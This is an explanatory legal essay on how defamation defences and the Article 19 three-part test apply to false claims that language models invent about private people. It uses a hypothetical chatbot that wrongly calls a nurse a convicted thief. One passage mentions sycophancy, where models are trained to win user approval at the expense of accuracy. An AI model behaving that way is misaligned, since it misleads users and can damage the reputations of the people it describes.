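# Defamation Defences and the Article 19 Test as Limits on AI-Generated Claims about Real People

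## The Article 19 test, the defences to defamation, and how models invent claims about people

Defamation means communicating to someone else a false statement that damages an identifiable person's reputation. Most legal systems give the injured person a remedy against whoever made the statement. They also limit that remedy, because people who face ruin for every honest mistake will keep quiet about true things that others need to know. This law developed before large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and the AI Overviews above Google's search results. These models can produce a false and damaging claim about a real person that no human composed, intended or read in advance. Lawyers, judges and AI companies disagree about whether the existing balance between reputation and speech can govern such claims.

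Two bodies of law set that balance. International human rights law, especially Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR), limits how far a state may restrict expression, including to protect reputation. Each country's defamation law then determines who can sue, for what, and with which defences.

In a hypothetical case, a clinic manager gives a chatbot the name of a nurse who has applied for a job and asks about her. The chatbot answers that she was convicted of stealing drugs from a hospital ward. In fact she reported the theft, and the court convicted a colleague. The manager believes the answer and hires someone else. Nobody at the developer (the company that builds or offers the model) had heard of the nurse or seen the claim before the manager read it.

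### The Covenant's three-part test

The United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), a treaty in force since 1976, protects both the nurse's good name and the exchange of information about her. Article 17 forbids "unlawful attacks" on a person's "honour and reputation" and gives everyone a right to legal protection against them. Article 2 requires each state to provide an effective remedy for violations of Covenant rights. A law that left the nurse with no recourse against anyone would be hard to reconcile with these two articles.

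Article 19(2) gives everyone the right to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds", through any medium. Because the right includes seeking and receiving, it covers the manager who asks as well as anyone who answers. The paragraph has no exception for false statements. Falsehood becomes relevant only under Article 19(3), which requires any restriction to be "provided by law" and necessary to protect the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals.

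The fullest official reading of these words is the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011). The Covenant set up the Committee, a body of eighteen experts, and a general comment is the Committee's published interpretation of an article. It does not bind states in the way the treaty does, but Coliver, in *Article 19*, expected it to carry strong weight in courts, especially in the Middle East and Asia, which have no regional human rights court.

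Even a libel suit between two private parties is a restriction by the state, because the state makes the law and its courts issue the order to pay or retract. The UN Human Rights Committee therefore applies the Covenant's obligations to every branch of government, including the judiciary, and expects proportionality from both the law and the courts that apply it.

The first requirement is legality. A rule counts as "law" for this purpose only if it is public, is precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and does not let officials restrict whatever they like. The Committee excludes "traditional, religious or other such customary law". Judge-made defamation law can still qualify, because the Committee accepts the law of contempt of court, which is also largely judge-made in common-law countries. A statute against "harmful AI output" with no further definition would be much more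 likely to fail, since developers could not tell from it which answers to prevent.

The restriction must also pursue an aim on Article 19's closed list. Reputation is on the list, so a remedy for the nurse easily meets this requirement. Preventing falsehood as such is not. In the Committee's view, the Covenant does not permit general bans on erroneous opinions or incorrect interpretations of past events. A state may therefore act against the chatbot's answer because it injures the nurse, but not because of its inaccuracy alone.

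Necessity is the demanding part of the test, and it includes proportionality. Under the Committee's formula, a restriction must be capable of achieving its protective purpose, be the least intrusive way to achieve it, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. Quebec's ban on commercial advertising in English, meant to protect French, failed because the province could have protected French without silencing anyone. Canada's transfer of a teacher to a non-teaching post, after the teacher had published material hostile to a religious community, passed because it protected the children of that faith in the school district. The state must also show, for the specific case, the precise threat and "a direct and immediate connection" between the expression and that threat, which the lost job provides in the nurse's case.

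The Committee adds that restrictions on online systems, including search engines, should generally be "content-specific". An order to stop a chatbot from repeating one false claim about a nurse is content-specific, unlike an order to shut the chatbot down.

Writers on AI policy often shorten the Article 19 test to "legality, necessity, proportionality". This leaves out the legitimate aim and splits necessity into two questions, whether any restriction is needed and whether this one is heavier than it has to be. Article 19 doesn't contain the word "proportionality"; the Committee derives it from "necessary". Usage can vary even within one paper. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) gives the test as "legality, legitimacy, and proportionality" when describing a UNESCO recommendation on AI, and as "legality, legitimacy, and necessity" a few paragraphs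 later. Leaving out the legitimate aim matters little for defamation, since nobody disputes that protecting reputation is legitimate and the arguments are about whether the law is clear and the restriction proportionate.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights has the same structure, and the Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026) uses it as its framework for AI systems.

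### What General Comment 34 asks of defamation law

Paragraph 47 of the general comment applies the test to defamation. It opens with a firm requirement that states must craft defamation laws carefully so that they do not stifle expression in practice. The specific demands that follow vary considerably in strength.

Truth is the simplest defence. Under paragraph 47, all defamation laws, criminal ones in particular, "should include such defences as the defence of truth". They should also not apply to statements that cannot be verified, which in practice means opinions. The paragraph does not specify who must prove truth, so a law that puts the burden on the defendant does not contradict its wording, though it might still fail the general requirement of necessity.

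The UN Human Rights Committee is much more tentative about honest mistakes. It says that, "at least with regard to comments about public figures", states should give "consideration" to not penalising untrue statements that someone published "in error but without malice". States are asked only to consider this, and public figures are the only people it clearly covers. The words "at least" leave room for a wider rule, but nothing here obliges a state to excuse an honest error about the nurse, who is a private person. The Committee also does not define malice, a word that English and American lawyers use differently.

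The Committee words the public-interest defence more firmly. However a state treats honest mistakes, its law "should" give a defence to critics whose subject is of public interest. The Committee does not require those critics to have acted with care or responsibility. National courts added that condition, so a state that protects only responsible publication gives somewhat less protection than a literal reading of the sentence would require, though its courts can reply that Article 17 must also be given weight.

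In the same paragraph, the Committee says that states should consider decriminalising defamation and that, if they keep the offence, they should apply it only in the most serious cases. Its only absolute position on criminal law here is that imprisonment is "never an appropriate penalty". People who want defamation to be a purely civil matter can fairly cite the Committee as leaning towards their view, but it has not declared every criminal defamation law unlawful. It also warns against excessive penalties in general and asks for reasonable limits on the legal costs a losing defendant has to reimburse. Those points apply to civil suits as much as to prosecutions, and for a small publisher the costs can be the larger threat.

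### What makes a statement defamatory

The details differ between countries, but a claim for defamation generally needs the following:

1. a statement of fact, or one that implies facts;
2. an identifiable person whom it concerns;
3. publication, which in this branch of law means communicating the statement to at least one person other than its subject;
4. damage to reputation, or a tendency to cause it;
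5. falsity, although in some systems the claimant need not prove it;
6. in some systems, fault on the part of the publisher.

In defamation law, a letter to one reader counts as publication. To assess damage, the English judge Diplock J asked whether a false statement would lower a person "in the estimation of right-thinking men". English law long presumed damage from anything in writing, but under the Defamation Act 2013 the claimant must show serious harm to reputation. A false claim that a nurse was convicted of theft would very probably meet either standard if it made the nurse lose a job.

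Falsity and fault are where legal systems part company, and the defences took their present shape around them.

### Truth

Truth is a defence because defamation law protects only the reputation a person deserves. The leading modern English decision, the House of Lords' *Reynolds v. Times Newspapers Limited and Others* (1999), quotes a judge of 1829 as saying that the law gives no damages for injury to "a character which he does not or ought not to possess". Substantial truth is enough, so a wrong date or a misspelt street does not defeat the defence. Motive is irrelevant, so a defendant who published a true statement out of spite still wins, with a minor exception for old convictions under the Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974.

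The English version puts the burden of proving that the words are true on the publisher, once the claimant has shown that they are damaging. According to the *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013), the official commentary on the English statute, it has long been no defence to prove that one was only repeating what somebody else had said. A newspaper that prints "a porter told us the nurse stole the drugs" therefore has to prove that she stole them, not just that the porter said so.

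The defence of truth protects only people who can prove what they say, so it doesn't help someone who was honest and careful but wrong, or someone who was right but cannot find a witness willing to come to court. Lord Nicholls, who gave the leading speech in *Reynolds*, acknowledged that such a strict rule has a "chilling" effect and that there must be exceptions. Reasonable publication and the American fault rules address this problem in different ways.

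### Reasonable publication

English law had long protected some false statements because of the occasion on which people made them. The standard example is a job reference, such as one a former ward manager gives an employer about the nurse. The manager has a duty to speak and the employer has an interest in hearing, so a "qualified privilege" protects frank communication between them. The claimant can defeat the privilege by proving malice, which means a dominant wish to injure, or publishing something without believing it or without caring whether it is true. Carelessness is not enough. The House of Lords, quoting an earlier case, explained that people form beliefs hastily and on poor evidence, and that such beliefs can still be honest.

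That privilege worked better for private exchanges than for the press, because a newspaper addresses everybody. *Reynolds* dealt with this problem. Albert Reynolds resigned as prime minister of Ireland in November 1994, and the *Sunday Times* published an article that, in his reading, accused him of deliberately misleading parliament and his cabinet colleagues. The jury found that the allegation was untrue but that neither the writer nor the editor had acted maliciously. It awarded no damages, and the judge substituted an award of one penny. The newspaper wanted a privilege for all political information, which a claimant could defeat only by proving malice. Mr Reynolds replied that people's protection would then depend entirely on the journalist's state of mind.

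The Lords refused the blanket privilege and chose a test of conduct. Whether the public interest justified the publication would depend on all the circumstances, and Lord Nicholls listed ten that could matter, among them:

- how serious the allegation is, and how far it concerns the public
- where the information came from, and what the publisher did to verify it
- how urgent the matter is
- whether the publisher asked the claimant for comment and printed the gist of the claimant's side
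- the tone of the piece

The *Sunday Times* failed mainly because its British edition had left out Mr Reynolds's explanation to parliament, which the writer knew about but did not believe. Lord Nicholls admitted that borderline cases would be uncertain and that uncertainty can deter publication. But he thought the standard required no more than the press already claimed to do.

Lord Nicholls was less comfortable about the burden of proof. The newspaper's counsel had suggested making the claimant prove that the publisher had been careless, and he saw the appeal of this, since freedom of expression is the starting point and limits on it are the exception. He left the burden on the publisher for practical reasons. The newspaper knows far more about how it prepared the story, and the burden would seldom decide a case.

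Later judges loosened the test. In the UK Supreme Court case *Flood v Times Newspapers Limited* (2012), the newspaper successfully defended a false report that there were grounds to suspect a policeman of taking bribes. Lord Phillips said verification required the journalist to believe the allegation and the belief to be reasonable. Parliament then replaced the judge-made defence with section 4 of the Defamation Act 2013. The defendant must show that the statement dealt with a matter of public interest, and that he "reasonably believed" its publication to be in the public interest. The *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* describe this belief requirement as having a subjective element (what the defendant believed at the time) and an objective one (whether the belief was reasonable). Courts must also allow for editorial judgement, whether or not the defendant is a media company.

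The change of wording was deliberate. The bill originally required that the defendant had "acted responsibly" and listed factors based on Lord Nicholls's ten. The government removed both, partly because it feared that publishers would start collecting evidence on every factor just in case. In *Serafin v Malkiewicz and others* (2020), the UK Supreme Court therefore corrected a lower court that had used the ten factors as a checklist. Some of the factors may still be relevant, but the test now concerns the defendant's belief. The Supreme Court approved a trial judge's interpretation that a belief is reasonable only after "such enquiries and checks as it is reasonable to expect" of that particular defendant. Courts expect more of a national newspaper than of a bereaved father giving an interview, which was the situation in the trial judge's case.

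So the English defence requires someone to have believed, before publishing, that publication was in the public interest, and to have checked enough to make that belief reasonable.

### Fault in American law

American defamation law developed from a different concern, that critics would censor themselves. In March 1960 the *New York Times* carried an advertisement, "Heed Their Rising Voices", that appealed for money to defend Martin Luther King. Some of its factual statements were wrong, and L. B. Sullivan, a city commissioner in Montgomery, Alabama, sued. Alabama law allowed truth as a defence, but the Supreme Court held that this was not enough, because critics who must guarantee every factual detail will hold back even statements they believe and could perhaps prove.

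In *Sullivan*, the Court held that a public official can recover damages for a falsehood about official conduct only by proving "actual malice". The Supreme Court Historical Society's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan (1964)* reproduces the Court's definition of the term as "knowledge of its falsity" or "reckless disregard of whether it was true or false". Ill will is neither required nor sufficient, so a reporter who detests a politician but honestly believes a false story does not act with actual malice. The rule was meant to protect political debate. The National Constitution Center's *New York Times Company v. Sullivan (1964)* quotes the Court's "profound national commitment" to debate that is "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open".

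The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc* traces how the Court approached the harder question of how far the protection should reach. In 1967 the Court extended the rule from officials to public figures. In 1971 a plurality of the justices seemed ready to apply it even to private individuals if the subject was of public interest. The Court considered that idea in *Gertz*. A Chicago policeman had shot and killed a youth, whose family hired the lawyer Elmer Gertz. A magazine linked to the John Birch Society, an ultraconservative group, portrayed Gertz as part of a Communist campaign against the police.

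In *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed course and let each state set its own standard for private claimants, as long as it did not impose "liability without fault". According to the decision's summary, the state has a greater interest in compensating private people because they have fewer ways of answering a false story than politicians and celebrities do, and have not chosen public life with the scrutiny it brings. The Court also did not want judges deciding case by case which topics are of public interest. Most states chose negligence, the failure to take the care a reasonable person or company would have taken. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but not punitive damages.

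The American and English rules both try to avoid silencing true speech, but in different ways. In England, the publisher has to prove its defence, which depends mostly on what the story was about and how the publisher handled it. The American rule depends mostly on who the claimant is, and puts the burden of proving fault on the claimant. General Comment 34's tentative sentence about errors "without malice" is close to *Sullivan* in spirit, while its firmer sentence about public interest is closer to *Reynolds*. A state could follow either model and comply with paragraph 47.

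### Civil rather than criminal liability

The fourth safeguard concerns what the law may do to a person who has defamed someone. In a civil case, the injured person sues and can win compensation or a correction. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and the defendant faces a criminal record and possibly prison. *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), which the House of Lords discussed in *Reynolds*, shows the danger of criminal prosecution. An Austrian court fined a magazine publisher for calling the Chancellor's behaviour "immoral" and "undignified". The only defence under the criminal code was to prove that the words were true, which is impossible for a value judgment. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 10.

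Governments have an obvious motive to use criminal defamation laws against critics, and a charge can do damage even without a conviction. The UN Human Rights Committee objects to charging someone with criminal defamation and then not bringing the case to trial promptly, because the pending charge keeps that person and others quiet. A civil suit can also intimidate, particularly where costs are high, but it cannot put a journalist in prison, and it needs a claimant with a reputation to defend.

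### If a newspaper had printed the story

Suppose a local newspaper, rather than a chatbot, had reported that the nurse had a conviction for stealing drugs from the ward. The report would meet every element of defamation because it makes a false statement of fact, names her, reaches thousands of readers and damages her reputation.

The defence of truth fails because the damaging claim, that she was the thief, is false. It does not help the newspaper that there was a theft on her ward and that she appeared in the court case. The newspaper also cannot defend itself by saying that it only repeated what someone told it.

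Under section 4 the subject is probably of public interest, since patients have reason to care about drugs going missing from hospitals. The defence then depends on how well the reporter checked the story. A conviction is among the easiest allegations to verify, because courts keep records of them. The allegation is also serious, and the story could have waited a day. A reporter who relied on a rumour and contacted neither the court nor the nurse would have great difficulty showing a reasonable belief. If the court office had confirmed the conviction by mistake and the nurse had declined to comment, the defence might well succeed, even though the story would be just as false and would hurt her just as much. English law accepts that she would bear a loss that was not her fault so that careful people can publish.

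In the United States the nurse is almost certainly a private figure, because reporting a crime at work does not by itself make someone a public figure. In most states she would need to show that the reporter was negligent, and a failure to check a public record would be good evidence of that. If she were the elected head of the county's health service and the story were about her conduct in office, she would have to prove that the reporter knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Mixing up two names in one's notes is careless but usually not reckless, so she could lose on facts that would win her the case as a private figure.

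The remedy must also pass the Article 19 test. Damages that reflect her loss, with a published correction, would pass because they rest on established law, serve a listed aim and restrict only the false claim. Closing the newspaper would fail on necessity, since a correction and compensation would protect her with far less intrusion. Imprisoning the reporter would fail the test whatever the facts.

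The chatbot's answer is more like a reference from a former manager than a newspaper report. Suppose the nurse's former ward manager honestly confused her with the colleague and told the clinic over the telephone that she was the thief. Because the manager gave this reference to one person with a reason to ask, English law would protect the manager even if the mistake was careless, unless the nurse could prove malice. The same false sentence may thus be actionable or not depending on who said it, to whom, and in what state of mind, even if she loses the same job. In each of these cases, a court can examine the belief and precautions of a person.

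### How a model comes to produce such a claim

Computer scientists usually call a model's false statements hallucinations. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) defines them as plausible but nonfactual content, which a model often gives without any sign that it is made up. "Fabricated claim" is a plainer name for a false statement that a model produces without a source. Cossio sorts the causes into the data, the model and the prompt, and the nurse's case could involve all three.

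A language model works on text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training sets these probabilities to match patterns in a huge body of text, and later training adjusts the model towards answers that people prefer. Software picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Suppose that after the nurse's name and a few words about the ward, the model gives "convicted" a probability of 0.3 and "praised" a probability of 0.1 (the numbers are invented). If the software picks strictly by these probabilities, about three answers in ten will continue with "convicted". The probabilities of later tokens then depend on that word, so a fluent and specific account of an offence, a year and a sentence is likely to follow,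 even though the basic loop includes no check of court records.

For a head of government this often works, because thousands of documents repeat the same facts and make a wrong continuation improbable. A private person may appear in few documents or none, so the model has little information about her and the probabilities depend mostly on what similar texts usually contain. For example, articles that mention a nurse, missing drugs and a courtroom are more often about nurses who stole drugs than about nurses who reported the theft. If a nurse reported a theft, her name appears near "theft" and "court", and the model can follow the usual pattern and describe her as the thief. The same risk applies to other whistleblowers, and to witnesses and victims.

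Models can also confuse people who share a name. A model processes a name as a sequence of tokens, and a basic model has no register with a separate entry for each person. If another nurse with the same name has a conviction, text about both women shapes the same associations, and an answer can attach one woman's record to the other's workplace. A careful human researcher would notice that the ages or cities do not match. A model may also keep the two women apart when the surrounding text contains enough detail, but a manager who types only a name gives it no such detail.

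The wording of the question also affects whether a model invents a claim. "Does this applicant have any criminal record?" can be answered "no", but "What was she convicted of?" presupposes a conviction, and the most likely continuation is often an answer that accepts it. Training can make this worse. The Council of Europe describes how developers adapt models to win the user's approval at the expense of accuracy, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

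Many products now try to reduce these errors through retrieval-augmented generation, which searches for documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps where training data is thin, because the model no longer relies on training alone. It also introduces a new kind of error, because the answer can contradict the retrieved page. Cossio classes this as an intrinsic hallucination; an extrinsic one conflicts with the training data or the outside world. In Cossio's example, an article states that the US drug regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary states that the regulator rejected it. A model can also drop a crucial detail. For example, a retrieved news report might read, "The nurse, who alerted managers to the theft, gave evidence against a colleague, who was later convicted." If the summary leaves out the words about the colleague, it wrongly reports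 that the nurse was convicted. The search can also return pages about someone with the same name, so the answer may be false even if every page is accurate.

This distinction affects what evidence is available. When an answer contradicts a page the system retrieved, anyone can compare the two and see where the error came in. If the claim arose only from patterns learned in training, there may be no document that contains it. How often each happens varies with the model and the task.

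Cossio reports a mathematical argument that developers cannot eliminate hallucination. In the argument, *f* is a function that gives the one correct output *f(s)* for each input *s*, and the language model is a computable function *h*, with *h[i]* its state after training stage *i*. The model hallucinates if, at every stage, *h[i](s)* differs from *f(s)* for some input *s*. The proof uses diagonalisation, a standard technique in the theory of computation. With the model's states and the inputs each listed in order, *f* is defined so that its answer to the first input differs from the first state's answer, its answer to the second input differs from the second state's, and so on. Every state is therefore wrong on at least one input. If *f* must differ, at each input, from all the states listed up to that point, every state is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

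The result is sound, but it proves only that for any model there is some set of correct answers that the model will miss. It does not estimate how often real models err or show that an error about a particular nurse was unavoidable. It also counts some replies as hallucinations that are not defamatory in law. If the right answer is that the nurse has no conviction and the model replies that it has no reliable information about her, the reply is a hallucination because it differs from *f(s)*, but it does not defame her. A developer who cannot make a model always right may still be able to make it decline to answer, or look up a record, when someone asks whether a private person is a criminal.

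A chatbot's false claim is also harder for the nurse to find than a newspaper's, which is the same in every copy she could buy. The Council of Europe describes generative AI as producing outputs unique to each user, for "an audience of one". Because the software picks tokens partly at random, it can invent a conviction one day and give a correct answer to the same question the next. The clinic's manager may be the only person who ever sees the claim, and the nurse may never learn why she did not get the job.

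## The view that limits on AI output must pass the Article 19 test

The law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, argues that freedom of expression applies to AI output because the people who read it have rights, even if the machine does not. The clinic manager who asked about the nurse has these rights, although no person composed the sentence the manager read. A government that wanted to ban such sentences could argue the opposite, that it was only regulating a faulty product, as it does when it bans a toaster that catches fire.

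### The rights of the person who asks

Media Defence's *The Right to Freedom of Expression Under International Law* treats the right to seek and receive information as distinct from the right to impart it. Article 19(2) sets no condition on who or what produced the information people seek and receive, and Aswad argues that this right therefore extends to AI output. A state that stops a chatbot from answering interferes with the asker's right and must justify the interference under Article 19(3).

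This argument applies even when information has no speaker. A government that forbade people to look at seismograph readings would restrict their access to information, even though nobody composed the readings. A ban on a book restricts its readers even if the author died two centuries ago. Joan Barata, a specialist in platform regulation, made a similar case at a symposium that the think tank The Future of Free Speech (2023) summarised. Barata called the subject unexplored territory but thought Article 19 most likely protects AI-generated content, because the article protects information however it is produced.

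Aswad's view allows limits on AI output that pass the test. If AI output fell outside Article 19, a government could order a chatbot to stop answering questions about ministers' expenses without having to justify the order. Under Aswad's view, the government would have to show that the order was based on a clear law, served an aim listed in Article 19 and was really needed, and it would probably fail. A law that compensates the nurse would have to meet the same requirements and has a good chance of doing so.

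### When a person repeats the answer

Aswad adds that people who share AI output as part of their own speech are exercising their right to impart information. Suppose a campaigner asks a chatbot to draft a leaflet about drug thefts at the hospital, reads the draft, agrees with it and hands out copies. The leaflet is now the campaigner's speech, so it has the same protection as if the campaigner had written it, and the campaigner can be sued for libel over it.

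This affects how a state should draft its rules. A rule about what a model may generate mainly affects people who want to read the output. A rule against publishing AI-generated text about named people would also restrict human speakers, including a campaigner who used AI to write a leaflet and checked every word against court records. The state would have to justify silencing that campaigner just as it would if the campaigner had written the leaflet by hand.

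### The objection that nobody is speaking

Much of the legal writing on AI and free speech is American, and *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) describes American law on the subject as unsettled. Peter Salib argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment does not protect AI output as speech. He rules out the possible speakers one at a time and concludes that no one with First Amendment rights is communicating anything.

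The developer builds a system that can produce almost anything, including opinions the developer would reject, and cannot specify or predict a particular answer. Salib compares the developer to a mother who has taught her child to be kind. If the child says "I love Aunt Jennifer", nobody concludes that the mother loves Jennifer, whom she may dislike. The user is not the speaker either, because users normally ask for something they do not already have. In another of Salib's examples, if Amber asks Betty for a haiku about fettuccine alfredo and Betty's poem wrongly puts cream in the sauce, the mistake is Betty's. By the same reasoning, neither the developer nor the clinic manager asserted that the nurse was a thief.

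The remaining possible holders of speech rights are the AI system and the company as a legal person. Salib accepts for the sake of argument that the system is a speaker, but the US Constitution gives no speech rights to foreigners abroad or to nonhumans. A federal appeals court once refused to recognise such rights for a talking cat. A corporation can assert only the speech rights of the people behind it, and Salib thinks none of those people has speech rights in the model's output.

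Salib accepts that listeners have a constitutionally protected interest, but considers it weak when the speaker has no rights. The main authority is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), in which the government refused a visa to a Belgian Marxist whom American academics had invited to speak. The Supreme Court held that he had no right to come and speak, and that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override the academics' interest in hearing him. In *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), the Court was similarly lenient toward a Californian rule that let prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

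The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that *Kleindienst* was really about immigration, where American courts defer heavily to the government. Salib answers with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another case about a foreigner whom the government wanted to exclude for communist publications. Bridges already lived in the United States and so had speech rights, and the Court protected him strongly. Both cases involved immigration, so Salib attributes the different results to whether the speaker had rights. *Pell*, which did not involve immigration, supports that reading.

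Salib considers false output easier to regulate than dangerous output, because listeners mainly benefit from help in finding the truth, and dangerous output, such as a recipe for a chemical weapon, may at least be accurate. Salib also explains the fault rules of *Sullivan* and *Gertz* as protection for human speakers, whose false statements may be mixed with valuable ones. If the speaker has no rights, the Constitution does not require that protection. Salib writes chiefly about safety regulation, but the same reasoning would let an American state hold a developer liable for a false claim about a politician without proof of actual malice.

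This is a serious argument about the First Amendment, but it is weaker against Aswad's argument. Article 19(2) of the Covenant expressly includes seeking and receiving information, so the listener's right does not have to be inferred from anyone else's. Article 19(3) applies the same test to every restriction, even when only listeners have rights. Aswad can also accept everything Salib says about developers, users and machines, because her argument does not require any of them to be the speaker. The remaining objection is that a state may need a much less powerful reason to stop a machine's false answer than to silence a person.

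### The European version of the argument

Marco Bassini's *Speech without a Speaker* (2025) bases a similar argument on the right to receive information, which the European Convention gives to "everyone". Bassini doubts that the argument should start with the speaker. The word "everyone" does not easily cover a machine, and only a victim of a violation can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. A reader who has lost access to information can be a victim in the ordinary sense.

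In *Cengiz v Turkey* (2015), some law professors who used YouTube complained that a Turkish court had blocked the whole site to prevent access to ten web pages. The European Court accepted them as victims, although the order was not directed at them, and found a violation of Article 10. Bassini also notes that the right to receive information can extend to culture and entertainment, so a chatbot's answer would not have to be about politics to be covered.

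Bassini's underlying reason is distrust of government, because a state that controls what language models may tell people also controls much of what people can find out. Bassini quotes the scholar Margot Kaminski's observation that, for the reader, censoring an algorithm's political novel is as bad as censoring Tolstoy's.

Bassini then separates coverage from protection. Speech is covered if a court must review any restriction on it, and protected if the restriction fails that review. A false claim about the nurse can be covered without being protected. Bassini accepts that a state may require AI systems not to produce defamatory statements, just as it may ban the systems from school examinations. The state still has to defend the rule under Article 10.

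*Cengiz* is weaker support than it first appears, because the people who posted videos on YouTube also had speech rights, and the professors complained about losing the chance to impart information as well as to receive it. Salib could therefore argue that the case involved protected speakers as well as protected listeners. The Council of Europe confirms that the European Court has not yet ruled on generative AI. The wording of Article 10 favours Bassini, but no decision has tested the argument on output with no human author.

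### What a false answer is worth to its reader

Digital Watch's *Navigating disinformation* notes that Article 19 covers false information too. A reader's interest in a false statement may still be weaker than their interest in a true one.

The manager wanted to know whether the nurse had a criminal record, and would have been better off with no answer than with the chatbot's false one. It is hard to find any interest on the reader's side that could compete with the nurse's lost job. The developer's interest in communicating the falsehood looks no stronger, and a Munich court gave little weight to Google's speech interest in such a dispute.

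A few people have good reason to see false claims that a model generates about real people. A researcher may need to see them to measure how often the model invents criminal convictions, a journalist to investigate the developer, and the person described to complain. A rule that made it unlawful to generate such claims for anyone would obstruct all three. The rule could avoid this by making an exception for research and reporting, and by following defamation law, which does not treat showing a statement only to its subject as publication.

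Removing a false answer harms readers far less than removing the true or harmless answers around it. Suppose a chatbot answers a thousand questions about nurses' professional records, and twenty of the answers are false and damaging (the numbers are invented). Readers lose almost nothing if a rule removes only those twenty, but if the developer reacts by refusing all thousand questions, 980 people lose an answer that was true or at least harmless. In *Cengiz*, too, the problem was the loss of other material along with the ten pages. Proportionality determines how much of this loss a particular remedy or filter may cause.

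Readers also have an interest in who decides that an answer is false. Suppose a chatbot correctly reports that a minister took a bribe, and the ministry orders the developer to remove this "fabricated claim". A newspaper that had printed the story would have a reporter and an editor willing to defend it. A developer has no particular reason to defend one sentence among billions and may comply. The people who wanted to know about the bribe may be the only ones with a reason to object, and Aswad and Bassini give them a legal basis to do so. I think this is the best reason to keep the listener's right even for a category of speech that is mostly worthless.

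### The Council of Europe on false output and Article 10

A reader's right may even count against the false answer. The Council of Europe describes fabricated claims as a risk to "an individual's right to access reliable information", which would mean that the chatbot's error also harms the manager. The Council adds that readers of a chatbot's answer may have no identifiable source to judge it by, whereas an article or a video has an author.

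European case law does not yet go that far. According to Bassini, the European Court referred in 1979 to the public's right to be "properly informed", but dropped the word "properly" from later judgments. The Court has since insisted on reliable information only from public authorities. The manager would therefore struggle to claim a human right to an accurate chatbot, although a state can still count readers' interest in accuracy as a reason to regulate.

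The Council of Europe's guidance note helps the nurse less than its title might suggest. Its discussion of reputation mostly concerns authors, whose standing suffers when a model attributes false information to them or summarises their work badly. The note largely excludes the right to private life under Article 8 of the Convention, which is the article under which the European Court protects reputation.

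On the speaker's side, the Council of Europe treats it as an open question whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression. It suggests considering:

- how far a person controlled the expression, and how far the system acted automatically
- the design choices behind the system, and the reasons for them
- the substance of what the person is conveying
- how closely the output reflects what the user meant

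The campaigner's leaflet fits these criteria well, especially if the campaigner supplied the facts and edited the draft. The answer about the nurse fits them poorly, since the manager asked a question and had no message to convey. But the criteria only determine whether the answer counts as somebody's expression, and the manager's right to receive information does not depend on that.

The note also asks states to deal with harmful and illegal content in a legitimate, necessary and proportionate way. It warns that companies' filters can remove too much or too little, particularly if they are automated and miss parody or context.

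### How the test reaches companies

The Covenant binds states, so a developer that refuses to discuss the nurse does not violate Article 19. If a parliament orders the refusal, the order must pass the three-part test, even though a company carries it out. If the developer decides for itself, the relevant standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed unanimously in 2011. They set out how governments and companies should identify, prevent, mitigate and remedy business-related human rights abuses. They are not a treaty, and a user cannot sue a developer simply for ignoring them.

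Aswad relies on standards of this kind when she argues that companies offering general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression. Companies do not make law, so for them the legality requirement of the three-part test means publishing rules that users can understand. The list of legitimate aims also constrains them, because it does not include commercial convenience. A developer that blocked all questions about a politician to avoid bad publicity would break no law, but it would fall short of the standard.

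Developers may reply that they have freedom of expression too. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), as Bassini explains, the US Supreme Court held that online platforms make protected expressive choices when they select and arrange other people's posts. A developer could argue that choosing which subjects its model will discuss is protected in the same way. Under the Guiding Principles, companies keep that freedom but should take other people's rights into account when they use it.

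Those people include the nurse, whose reputation Article 17 protects, so a developer that follows the Guiding Principles must try to prevent fabricated claims about her while still answering legitimate questions. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that includes technology companies and human rights groups, notes that under the Principles, states should also make laws that "do not constrain but enable" companies' respect for human rights. A liability rule that developers could satisfy only by refusing to discuss real people would constrain that respect. The Initiative therefore urges governments to be cautious about shifting legal liability for AI-generated content.

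### Checking the companies' own rules

Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, has tried to make the Article 19 test usable inside companies. The position paper *AI Usage Policies Should Be Aligned with International Human Rights Law* (2026) turns legality, legitimacy, and necessity and proportionality into criteria for the misinformation and disinformation rules in usage policies, which companies set for people who use their models. Machine-learning teams can check a rule against the criteria while drafting it.

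Calvet-Bademunt applied the criteria to the public policies of eight leading providers as they stood on January 21, 2026, and found three recurring faults. Some prohibitions were vague, as a ban on "misleading content" would be without a definition. Providers did not specify clearly enough what harm the forbidden content would cause, and they wrote little about less restrictive alternatives, such as adding a correction instead of refusing.

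*Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2023), an earlier comparison by The Future of Free Speech, also found that chatbot policies did not align with its human rights benchmark, though it acknowledged that the Covenant does not apply directly to companies. So the pattern has lasted through several generations of models. However, both studies examined written policies, and a company may enforce a vague policy carefully or not at all.

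The criteria would need some changes to cover fabricated claims about individuals. Disinformation rules mainly address users who want to deceive the public, whereas the clinic manager asked an honest question and the model supplied the falsehood. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Policies and Enforcement* distinguishes usage policies, which govern users, from model policies, which govern what the model does. Anyone checking how a developer protects the nurse would have to look at the model policy.

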